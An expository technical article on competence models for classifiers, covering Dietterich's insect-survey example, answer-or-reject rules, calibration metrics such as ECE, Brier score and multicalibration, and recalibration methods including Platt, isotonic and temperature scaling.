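# Competence models for classifiers and language models: recalibration, anomaly detection and the IID assumption

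## What a competence model is

A competence model is a function that estimates, for each input, how much trust a classifier's answer deserves. If the estimate is high enough, the system gives the answer. If not, it declines to answer and passes the case on, usually to a person. The term in this sense comes from Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University.

Scientists judge the health of freshwater streams by the insects that live in them. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency surveys stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies every year. Field workers collect specimens with a kicknet, and laboratory experts slowly identify each one at least to its genus. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes how his group trained a computer vision system to identify the insects from photographs. The training images covered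 54 taxonomic groups, with 100 specimens of each, and Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, reports an accuracy of about 90%.

The group then considered what real samples would contain. About 1,200 species of freshwater insect live in the United States and some 76,000 worldwide, and a kicknet also brings up worms, leaves, twigs and trash. The classifier had learned to divide all possible images into 54 regions, so it gives even a photograph of a twig the name of an insect. Dietterich and his colleagues tried discarding answers with low confidence, but this rule rejected 20% of the insects it should have accepted, sending them back to the expert unnecessarily, and accepted 20% of the objects it should have rejected, which were then counted as insects. Ten years later Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, still listed the problem as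 unsolved.

The 90% figure applies only to photographs of the 54 groups, so it is not enough to decide when the survey should use the classifier's answer.

### The classifier and its data

A classifier takes an input x (here a photograph) and chooses one of K classes (here 54 taxa). A neural network first turns the photograph into a list of numbers z, its features. It then computes a score for each class k, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features: ℓ_k = w_k · z. A logit can take any value, so a function called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

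p̂(y = k | x) = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

The hat marks an estimate, and P(y = k | x) without the hat is the true probability. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the predicted class ŷ is the one with the largest value. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities must add up to one over the classes in the training set, which have no "none of these" option, so even when the input is a leaf, all the probability is divided among the 54 insects.

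The weights are learned from training data, a set of labelled examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_N, y_N). Developers keep a further set of labelled examples out of training and use this held-out set to test the classifier, correct its probabilities and choose thresholds. The training examples are unsuitable for these purposes because the network was fitted to them and does better on them than it will on new examples.

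### The IID assumption and exchangeability

Results on held-out data say something about future inputs only if the two have a common source. Write Z_i for the example (x_i, y_i). Examples are independent and identically distributed, or IID, if each follows the same distribution P and none carries information about any other, so that the probability of the whole set is a product:

P(Z_1, …, Z_n) = P(Z_1) × P(Z_2) × … × P(Z_n)

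The IID assumption is that training, held-out and test examples are all drawn independently from the same distribution. It is easy to break by accident. Two photographs of the same stonefly are not independent, and putting one in the training set and the other in the test set will make the measured accuracy too high. A new lamp in the laboratory changes how the photographs look, so those taken afterwards come from a different distribution. This matters because, as Dietterich notes, learning theory offers guarantees only when the training and test distributions are the same.

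Exchangeability is a weaker condition than IID and is often enough. Examples are exchangeable if (Z_1, …, Z_n) has the same joint distribution as (Z_π(1), …, Z_π(n)) for every reordering π. IID examples are always exchangeable, because their joint probability is a product and the order of the factors doesn't matter. But exchangeable examples need not be IID. If you draw two insects without replacement from a tray of three stoneflies and two mayflies, the second draw depends on the first, yet "stonefly, then mayfly" has probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3 and "mayfly, then stonefly" has probability 2/5 × 3/4 = 0.3.

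If we score n + 1 exchangeable examples and no scores tie, the last example is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. Dietterich (2024) uses this fact in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* to prove that the set of answers output by conformal prediction contains the right one with a chosen probability.

### Answer or reject

The design itself is short. In Dietterich, in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, the system computes a score comp(x) for the query x and compares it with a threshold τ:

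if comp(x) > τ, answer ŷ; otherwise, reject.

When a classifier rejects an input, it gives no label. In the stream survey, a taxonomist would then look at the specimen. The simplest competence function is the classifier's own top probability, comp(x) = max_k p̂(y = k | x), which is essentially what the Oregon State group tried first. Better functions correct that probability with held-out data or measure how much the input differs from the training data. Raising the threshold lowers the coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer. It also lowers the risk, the error rate on those answers, if the score ranks inputs well.

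The best value of τ depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a rejection. Dietterich treats rejection as another action with its own loss, such as an expert's time, and chooses the action with the smallest expected loss. Let a wrong label have a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected loss of 1 − p, so answering is better than rejecting when p > 1 − c. If the loss from using the expert's time is a tenth of the loss from a wrong entry in the survey, the threshold is 0.9. This rule depends on accurate estimates of p.

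### Four threats to competence

Dietterich lists four situations in which a classifier's answer is suspect, each with a different remedy. An ordinary classifier will answer in all four. His working definition of epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove, provided the features and the labelling process stay the same, and he classes all other uncertainty as aleatoric.

An input may lie near a decision boundary, the border between two predicted classes. Suppose two genera look alike from below and the photograph does not show the mouthparts that distinguish them. A thousand more photographs from below would not reduce the uncertainty, so it is aleatoric. A second camera might remove it, but that would change the features. With few examples, the position of the boundary is also uncertain, and that part of the uncertainty is epistemic.

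Noisy labels are another problem. If experts disagree about very young larvae, the training labels for those larvae will be unreliable, and more labels from the same experts will reproduce the disagreement. This uncertainty is also aleatoric, under a definition that holds the labelling process fixed. Uncertainty is epistemic when an input has little training data nearby, such as a rare colour form of a known species, because more specimens would resolve it.

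The last source of uncertainty is a novel class, a category absent from the training labels. Researchers usually call this uncertainty epistemic as well, since it comes from ignorance and not from chance. But the definition fits badly, because more data from the same 54 groups would never include the missing species. Somebody has to notice that it is missing and add a label for it.

Accurate probabilities deal with ambiguity and noise. If two classes are equally likely, each should get 0.5, and a probability threshold can flag the input as uncertain. Accurate probabilities are a poor defence against sparse data and novel classes, so Dietterich uses anomaly detection for these, scoring inputs by how much they differ from the training data. Dietterich therefore argues that a competence model should combine the two kinds of uncertainty. One way is to answer only if the anomaly score is below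 one threshold and the corrected probability is above another.

The framework assumes IID data but allows novel classes to appear in use. *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2021) models queries as coming from a mixture (1 − α)D_0 + αD_a, where D_0 is the training distribution, D_a the distribution of the new classes and α their share. Strictly speaking, the new classes break the IID assumption, but inputs from the known classes still look as they did in training. Dietterich sets aside other kinds of distribution shift, such as a change of camera, and adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has altered to fool the classifier. He also omits text, time series and other structured data.

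### Competence, confidence and average accuracy

Confidence is the probability that a system gives to its own answer being right, which can differ from the actual chance that the answer is right. For example, some caddisfly larvae build cases out of plant matter, so the softmax might well give a scrap of leaf a probability of 0.97 for one of those species. The confidence is then 0.97, but the chance of a correct answer is zero because the leaf is not a larva.

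Competence describes how reliable a classifier is on a single input, whereas average accuracy is measured over a whole data set. In an interview with Neumann (2019), in *AI Profiles*, Dietterich said that machine learning has methods that are accurate in aggregate, but "we struggle to provide point-wise quantification of uncertainty". In one of his lecture examples, 70% of the data belong to class 1, and a classifier always predicts class 1 with probability 0.7. Its average accuracy is 70%, and Dietterich calls it perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probability matches how often it is right. It is also useless, because it gives every input the same probability, so no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

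### Competence as a probability: the ALICE score

Dietterich leaves comp(x) open, and any score that ranks inputs well will do. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, proposed a stricter definition. The user picks an error function E, which measures how far the classifier's output f(x) is from the true label y, and a tolerance δ. The classifier's δ-competence at x is the probability

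p( E(y, f(x)) < δ | x )

and the classifier is δ-ε competent at x if this probability exceeds ε. If E is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, and δ lies between the two, the definition reduces to the probability that the answer is right. Other choices are possible: a stream survey might forgive a wrong genus within the right family. If the true class is not among those the classifier can output, the error is infinite by definition, so a novel class always counts as incompetence.

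Nobody has the true label once the system is in use, so the probability needs an estimate. The ALICE score, named after the initials of the paper's title, is a product of two factors:

p(D | x) × Σ_k 1[E(k, f(x)) < δ] · p̂(k | x, D)

D is the event that x comes from the training distribution. Rajendran and LeVine fit a Gaussian distribution to the network's features for each predicted class and measure how far x lies from each one. They then find the share of training points that lie at least as far out, and use the largest share over all classes as the first factor. The second factor is a sum over the possible labels k. The bracket equals 1 when the classifier's output would be within tolerance if k were the true label, and 0 otherwise. The weight p̂(k | x, D) comes from a second, simpler classifier fitted to the same features. If only the correct label is within tolerance, the sum reduces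 to the weight of the predicted class, so an input with a first factor of 0.9 and a weight of 0.8 scores 0.72. A leaf with a first factor of 0.02 cannot score above 0.02, however high its softmax confidence. The formula cautiously assumes that the classifier is never competent outside its training distribution.

To test ALICE, Rajendran and LeVine trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and mixed its test photographs with pictures of house numbers, for which the network has no correct label. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, measured how well each score ranked the photographs above the house numbers. With nine house numbers to every photograph, ALICE reached 0.868, the softmax probability 0.458, and Trust Score, an earlier method based on distances to the classes, 0.518. Without its first factor, ALICE fell to 0.100, which is the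 share of photographs in the mix. In another experiment, they removed 95% of the training images for five of the ten classes. ALICE still ranked those classes well, while the softmax probability and Trust Score failed to.

ALICE has almost no advantage on ordinary test data. For a well-trained network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, ALICE scored 0.978 and the softmax probability scored 0.975. House numbers are also easy to detect as unfamiliar, and a stonefly from an unlisted class would be a harder test. Dietterich points out that images from another data set differ in their overall statistics, whereas images of novel classes come from the same camera and look much like those of the known classes.

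Defining competence at a single input does not provide a guarantee for that input. Dietterich cites a theorem by Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani that rules out pointwise guarantees for prediction intervals without assumptions about the distribution. A method can instead guarantee a success rate over all queries from the training distribution.

### Where the idea came from

The option to decline is much older than the term. C. K. Chow, who worked on machine reading of printed characters, gave it a mathematical form in 1957 and returned to it in 1970. His rule, derived above, is to reject when the top probability falls below one minus the penalty for a rejection. If the probabilities are the true ones, no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate.

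In the 1990s, researchers who combined several classifiers began to use a local notion of competence. Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer (1997) found the training examples nearest to a query and let the classifier that had done best on those examples decide. They used local competence to choose which classifier would answer, not to decide when to abstain.

Neither line of work did much to handle inputs that belong to no known class. Dietterich discussed this problem in his 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the source of the insect story. He described "unknown unknowns", aspects of the world that a system's model leaves out, and proposed putting an anomaly detector in front of the classifier to screen each query. By 2021 his talks included the heading "competence modeling", which he applied to an AI assistant that forecasts the range of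 its own performance before a person lets it act. His 2024 lecture on uncertainty ends with language models and the answers they make up.

### Language models in brief

A language model is, at each step, a classifier. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns these into probabilities for the next one. To write an answer, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer s, made up of the tokens z_1, …, z_T, to a prompt x is therefore a product, as Dietterich sets out:

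P(s | x) = P(z_1 | x) × P(z_2 | z_1, x) × … × P(z_T | z_1, …, z_{T−1}, x)

If each token in a twenty-token answer has a probability of 0.95, the answer has a probability of about 0.36 (0.95^20). This is the probability that the model produces that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is true.

Developers train such a model in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust its weights so that it predicts the next token across a very large body of text. The text provides its own labels, because the correct answer at each point is the token that comes next. In post-training, developers turn the predictor into an assistant. They train it on example answers and then use reinforcement learning, which makes answers more probable if they score highly with human raters, a model of those raters or an automatic check. After that, the model's probabilities are no longer just estimates of how often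 a token comes next in human writing, because they also depend on what was rewarded.

To pick the next token, the system can either always take the most probable one or sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Before the softmax, the system divides the logits by a number T, called the temperature. In the example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87, while temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. With sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, which may differ only in wording or contradict each other.

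## Calibration: when a stated probability is right

The rule for answering or rejecting compares a probability with a threshold, so how well it works depends on how accurate that probability is. Nine in ten of the answers a classifier gives with a confidence of 0.9 should be right. Researchers call this property calibration, but they use the word for several conditions, and nobody can check the strongest one.

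### The ideal

Ideally, the classifier's estimate would equal the true conditional probability for every input x and every class k:

p̂(y = k | x) = P(y = k | x)

The threshold rule would then give the smallest expected loss on each photograph. Dietterich defines a well-calibrated classifier this way, and adds that the true probability at a single point cannot be measured without many identical examples.

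Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.8 of showing a certain genus. A taxonomist examines the specimen, and whether or not it belongs to the genus, the result is compatible with 0.8. To test the number, the laboratory would need many different specimens with identical photographs, and even a hundred would leave a standard error of 0.04. In practice no photograph recurs. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) makes the same point about a 70% forecast of rain, which can be checked against the record of all days with that forecast but not against one day's weather.

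Any practical test therefore has to pool different inputs. One option is to pool the examples nearest to the query. If three of the seven nearest belong to class 1, the estimate is 3/7. This works only if the neighbours have about the same true probability as the query, which is hard to ensure for photographs. The usual test instead pools inputs that the classifier gave about the same probability, however different they look. It shows whether 0.8 is right on average for all photographs that get 0.8, but not whether it is right for this photograph.

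People often confuse calibration with giving the correct probabilities for each input. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) collects examples of this confusion from the literature and shows that a classifier can be calibrated on average, have the best possible accuracy and still give probabilities far from the true ones. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) proves that there are infinitely many calibrated classifiers. Any classifier that sorts inputs into groups and gives each input the class frequencies of its group is calibrated, whatever the sorting rule. If each input has its own group, this is the ideal classifier, and if there is only one group, every input gets the same probabilities.

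### The top answer and the whole vector

The weakest condition in common use concerns only the predicted class ŷ and its confidence s(x), the largest of the K probabilities:

P(y = ŷ | s(x) = s) = s, for every value s

Calibration of the top answer pools all predicted classes, so errors on one class can offset errors on another. Gupta and Ramdas found this in a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Among images with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the average confidence was 0.545 and the accuracy was nearly the same. But the accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one of the classes and about 0.9 when it predicted another. They therefore propose a stricter condition, in which the confidence must be right for each predicted class separately. This condition is more useful because a user always sees the label along with the confidence.

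Calibration of the whole vector is stronger still. Among all inputs that receive the same K probabilities q = (q_1, …, q_K), each class k must occur with frequency q_k:

P(y = k | p̂(x) = q) = q_k, for every k and q

Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an example with three classes in which the probabilities of the top answer and of each class taken separately are calibrated, but the full probability vector is not. When the classifier outputs (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the true frequencies are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). When it outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), they are (0, 0.7, 0.3). The 0.1 for class 1 is wrong for each output, but it counts as calibrated when class 1 is taken separately because the true frequencies, 0.2 and 0, average to 0.1.

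Whether the whole vector needs to be calibrated depends on the losses. If every wrong label is equally bad, the decision to answer or reject needs only the top probability. But if a self-driving car gives 90% probability to an empty road, its decision should also depend on whether the other 10% is for a person or an animal. The number of possible vectors grows so fast with the number of classes that, according to Gupta and Ramdas, whole-vector calibration becomes infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes, and the insect classifier has 54. Most evaluations, including the example below, therefore use the top answer.

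### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose an insect classifier labels 1,000 held-out photographs, and its confidence takes only three values:

| Confidence | Photographs | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 430 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.60 is on the diagonal and the points for the two higher confidences are below it, so the classifier is overconfident at those two. In practice, confidences take many values, so the evaluator first divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten, and plots each bin's share of right answers against its average confidence. The bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of examples.

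Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of examples n_b in each bin b:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.06. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) introduced this measure and the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.09.

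### How binning distorts ECE

Binning can hide errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. Suppose the 200 photographs in the last row had two confidences: 100 had 0.58, with 70 right, and 100 had 0.62, with 50 right. In a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so the gap is zero. If the two groups are put in separate bins, each has a gap of 0.12, and the ECE of the whole set rises from 0.06 to 0.084. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data binning can only lower the measured error. They also tested an ImageNet classifier after a standard correction of its probabilities. With the usual 15 bins, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

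Limited data can also cause an error in the opposite direction, making ECE too high. If a calibrated classifier gives ten photographs a confidence of 0.8, it will often get seven or nine right instead of eight. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.10 between confidence and accuracy in a bin of ten, compared with about 0.01 in a bin of 1,000. Because ECE uses absolute values, gaps in different bins cannot cancel. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier with realistic confidences. On samples of 200, ECE with 15 equal-width bins was consistently large.

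More bins therefore reduce the cancellation but increase the noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that bins holding equal numbers of examples give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. They also compared three ways of correcting the probabilities of ten networks. Choosing by the usual ECE gave the best method for only three networks. Choosing by their own version, which uses the most bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, gave the best method for seven.

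Even without bins, ECE can jump when the predictions hardly change. If all 200 photographs had a confidence of exactly 0.60, they would add nothing to the exact ECE. If half had 0.599, with 70 right, and the other half had 0.601, with 50 right, they would add 0.02. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) describes an alternative called the distance to calibration, which is roughly how far the predictions would have to move to become calibrated. It changes only slightly in such a case.

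Another approach is to learn a correction of the confidences on one part of the data and measure how much it reduces the loss on the rest. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss for which the largest possible reduction equals the exact ECE, so any learned correction gives an estimate that is, on average, no higher than the truth. The paper tests this on the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers, with artificial labels drawn from known probabilities so that the true error is known. Most estimators that used the same data for fitting and measuring were too high in 69% to 98% of the trials, while the versions of V-ECE were too high in 13% to 34%. A reported ECE of 0.02 from a few hundred examples is therefore weak evidence unless the report also gives the binning and an estimate of the noise.

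### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence s_i and the outcome r_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (s_i − r_i)²

In the example, each right answer at 0.95 adds 0.05² to the total, and each wrong one adds 0.95². The three rows add 64.25, 57 and 48, and dividing the total by 1,000 gives a score of 0.169, where lower is better.

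If an answer has probability q of being right and the classifier gives it confidence s, the expected squared difference is (s − q)² + q(1 − q). The smallest value comes from s = q, so the true probability always gets the best expected score. Statisticians call scores with this property proper. The same formula, applied to each bin, splits the Brier score into two parts:

Brier = Σ_b (n_b / n)(confidence_b − accuracy_b)² + Σ_b (n_b / n) accuracy_b (1 − accuracy_b)

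The first sum measures calibration and is 0.005 in the example. The second sum, called refinement, is 0.164. Refinement is small when the accuracy in each bin is close to 0 or 1, that is, when the classifier separates right answers from wrong ones. The two sums add up to exactly the score when all examples in a bin have the same confidence. Almost all of this classifier's score is refinement, so correcting its overconfidence would improve the score very little.

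Calibration error and refinement error can also reach their minima at different times during training, as *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) found for an image network. Developers usually stop training when the total loss on held-out data is lowest, which is a compromise between the two. In the paper's experiments, stopping when refinement error was lowest and correcting the calibration afterwards gave a lower final loss on a range of tasks.

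### Calibration is not discrimination

A predictor like the one in Dietterich's lecture example would give all 1,000 answers the same confidence, here 0.775. Since 775 of the answers are right, its ECE is 0, which is better than the original classifier's. The Brier score correctly ranks the original classifier ahead, but only slightly, with 0.169 against 0.174 for the constant predictor.

The constant predictor lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.65 for the original classifier and 0.5, or chance, for the constant one. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, a 2025 guide to checking statistical models, shows the same contrast in real models.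 A model that predicts the same probability of finding roaches everywhere is calibrated but useless. A better model can tell likely places from unlikely ones but is underconfident where there are no roaches.

AUROC has the opposite blind spot. If every right answer had a confidence of 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50, AUROC would be a perfect 1, but nobody could set a sensible threshold from the numbers alone. To see how both properties affect decisions, apply the earlier threshold of 1 − c, where c is the cost of a rejection relative to a wrong answer. The table adds a corrected version of the classifier, in which 0.95 becomes 0.86 and 0.80 becomes 0.75:

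| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Average loss, c = 0.1 | Average loss, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06 | 0.169 | 0.65 | 0.120 | 0.205 |
| Always 0.775 | 0 | 0.174 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.225 |
| Corrected | 0 | 0.164 | 0.65 | 0.100 | 0.205 |

When the penalty for a rejection is 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, so the original classifier answers the 500 photographs to which it assigns confidence 0.95. It gets 70 of them wrong, for a penalty of 70, whereas rejecting all 500 would have given a penalty of 50. Its overconfidence makes it do worse than the other two predictors, which reject everything. When the penalty for a rejection is 0.3, the threshold is 0.7. The original and corrected classifiers then reject the 200 least certain photographs, but the constant predictor can only answer all the photographs or none.

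A competence model therefore needs both calibration and discrimination. Many papers report accuracy, AUROC and ECE side by side, but according to Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, this does not show how good the resulting decisions are. They propose averaging the loss over a range of rejection costs, which penalises both overconfidence and poor ranking.

### Errors that cancel between groups

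The 200 photographs with a confidence of 0.60 looked perfectly calibrated in the reliability diagram. Suppose that 100 of them show mature larvae, all identified correctly, and the other 100 show very young larvae, only 20 of them identified correctly. The total is still 120 correct out of 200, but the confidence is 0.40 too low for the mature larvae and 0.40 too high for the young ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the same numbers for a cancer test. Among people given a risk of 0.6, everyone in one group might have cancer, while only 20% of another group does.

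The grouping loss is the part of the expected score that comes from such mixtures. For the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs with the same confidence, which for these 200 photographs is 0.4², or 0.16. Refinement consists of the grouping loss and the uncertainty that no classifier using the same inputs could remove. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that a correction that uses only the confidence cannot reduce the grouping loss, because it must treat all 200 photographs alike. To reduce it, the competence model needs more information about the input, such as the size of the larva.

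True probabilities are unknown, so nobody can measure the grouping loss exactly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound by dividing inputs with similar confidence into regions and comparing accuracy across the regions. They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, especially under distribution shift.

Multicalibration is a way to limit such errors without demanding the ideal. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) defined it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, a paper about fairness. They were worried about lenders who give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If the number matches the community's average, the prediction is calibrated for that group, but it harms the members who would repay. Their definition starts from a collection C of groups, which may overlap. Applied to the confidence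 in an answer, it requires that

|P(answer is right | x in S, s(x) = v) − v| ≤ α

for every group S in C and, apart from a small share of exceptions, every value v. With "very young larvae" as one of the groups, the example fails at v = 0.60 for any tolerance α below 0.4.

The strength of the condition depends on C. If C contained every possible subgroup, the predictions would have to be essentially perfect, and a small sample isn't enough to learn such predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit C to groups that are large enough and that a simple computation can identify, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. Their algorithm repeatedly finds a group and a predicted value where the predictions are off, and adjusts them. They prove that it can make any predictor multicalibrated without increasing its squared error.

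Industry was slow to adopt multicalibration. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) blame the need to list the groups by hand, the computation required and the risk of making predictions worse. Their method, developed mainly at Meta and used there in hundreds of models, takes a list of features and uses decision trees to find the groups where the predictions are off. In live comparisons, it did significantly better than a standard correction based on the score alone for 24 of 27 models. Still, a separate multicalibration step is not always worth the held-out data it uses. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which ordinary calibration methods achieved better multicalibration on some tasks.

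Researchers have also applied multicalibration to the confidence scores of language models. Multicalibration's guarantee covers only groups represented in the held-out data.

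## Recalibration on held-out data

The corrected insect classifier gave 0.86 where the original gave 0.95, and 0.75 where the original gave 0.80. The corrected values are the shares of right answers among the held-out photographs at each original confidence. Recalibration is the general way to learn such a correction. It leaves the classifier f unchanged and adds a second function g, so the system's confidence is g(f(x)).

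Developers train the classifier on the training set and then freeze it. They run it on every held-out example and record a score s_i, such as the confidence, and the outcome r_i (1 for right, 0 for wrong). They fit g to these pairs. Because g uses only the classifier's outputs, the method also works on a model whose weights are secret.

The held-out examples have to be new to the classifier. On its own training data, a network might be right 99 times in 100 at a confidence of 0.95, and a map fitted there would raise 0.95 to 0.99. According to *Probability calibration*, a guide from the widely used software library scikit-learn, this mistake gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1. Developers with few labels can use cross-validation instead of permanently setting examples aside. They divide the data into, say, five parts and train five classifiers, each on four of the parts. They then fit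 a map to each classifier's scores on the part it has not seen. For a new input, the system averages the five corrected probabilities.

### Platt scaling

John Platt published his method in 1999 for support vector machines, a type of classifier that outputs a score of any size but no probability. Platt scaling passes the score z through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

g(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

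The number a stretches or shrinks the scores, and b shifts them all up or down. Developers choose the a and b that minimise the log loss on the held-out pairs:

−Σ_i [r_i ln g(z_i) + (1 − r_i) ln(1 − g(z_i))]

A right answer with a probability of 0.95 adds 0.05 to the summed log loss and a wrong answer with the same probability adds 3.0, so the fit penalises confident errors heavily. Like the Brier score, the log loss is proper.

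For the insect classifier, the score can be the log-odds of its confidence, ln(s / (1 − s)). Confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 have log-odds of 2.94, 1.39 and 0.41. The log loss on the 1,000 held-out photographs is lowest at about a = 0.54 and b = 0.25, which gives corrected confidences of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62. The observed shares were 0.86, 0.75 and 0.60. The fit is close but not exact because the curve has only two parameters.

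Some software applies the formula to the probability instead of its log-odds. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions with many other maps in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. On two-class problems, the log-odds version was one of the three best methods overall, while the probability version made some classifiers worse.

### Binning and isotonic regression

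Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. It sorts the held-out scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. With one bin for each of the insect classifier's three confidences, it gives exactly 0.86, 0.75 and 0.60. When scores are more varied, different scores in the same bin get the same probability, and two close scores on either side of a boundary can get very different ones.

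Isotonic regression lets the data choose the bins. Its only requirement is that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Among all maps that satisfy this, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, Σ_i (r_i − g(s_i))². An algorithm from 1955 called pool-adjacent-violators finds the solution:

1. Sort the examples by score, and give each one its own outcome, 0 or 1, as a starting value.
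2. Look for two neighbouring values in the wrong order, with the higher one first.
3. Merge them into a block and give the block their average, weighted by the number of examples.
4. Repeat until no neighbours are in the wrong order.

Suppose five photographs, in order of increasing score, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third values are in the wrong order, so the algorithm replaces both with their mean, 0.5. The values are now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, which never decrease, so the algorithm stops. Sometimes one merge makes another necessary. For example, the outcomes 0, 1, 1, 0 first become 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5, and then 0, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67.

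Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but its main weakness is that it overfits small held-out sets. In the example, it gives a probability of 1 based on two photographs. Its output also rises in steps. Berta and colleagues found that a variant that joins the steps with straight lines did better than the standard form.

### Temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration

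These maps correct one number at a time. To correct a vector of K probabilities, developers can fit a separate map for each class against all the others, then rescale the results to add up to one. When K is large, each map may have too few labelled examples of its own class. With 54 taxa and 5,000 held-out photographs, each would have only about 93 on average.

Temperature scaling uses a single number for all classes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) proposed dividing every logit by a temperature T before the softmax. Systems that sample text do the same, but temperature scaling uses the T that minimises the log loss on held-out labels. Suppose a network gives its first, second and third choices logits of 4, 2 and 0 on each of 100 photographs. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A taxonomist finds that the first choice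 is right for 67 photographs, the second for 24 and the third for 9, so the average log loss is 0.98. With a temperature of 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss falls to 0.83, almost exactly its minimum.

A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence and one below 1 corrects underconfidence, so a single temperature cannot correct a network that is overconfident about stoneflies and underconfident about mayflies. Guo and colleagues therefore also tried two maps with more parameters. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and shift. Matrix scaling replaces the logits ℓ with Wℓ + b, where W is a K × K matrix, so each class's corrected score can depend on the logits of all the other classes. For 54 taxa, W and b together have 2,970 parameters.

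Dirichlet calibration, which Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, introduced, makes a correction of the same form to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities:

g(p̂) = softmax(W ln p̂ + b)

Dirichlet calibration is named after the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over vectors of probabilities. Unlike temperature scaling, it can correct confusions between particular classes. For example, if the network often mistakes one mayfly genus for another, the method can move probability from the second genus to the first. It also adds regularisation, a penalty in the fit that discourages large corrections when there is little evidence for them.

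Recalibration maps with many parameters can work, but only with a penalty suited to the problem. In the comparison by Berta and colleagues, neither matrix scaling nor Dirichlet calibration did much better than temperature scaling. The best method for multiclass problems was structured matrix scaling, which has as many parameters as matrix scaling but adds a penalty that depends on the number of classes and held-out examples. On image tasks, it beat about 95% of the other methods on average.

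### Why a few thousand labels can be enough

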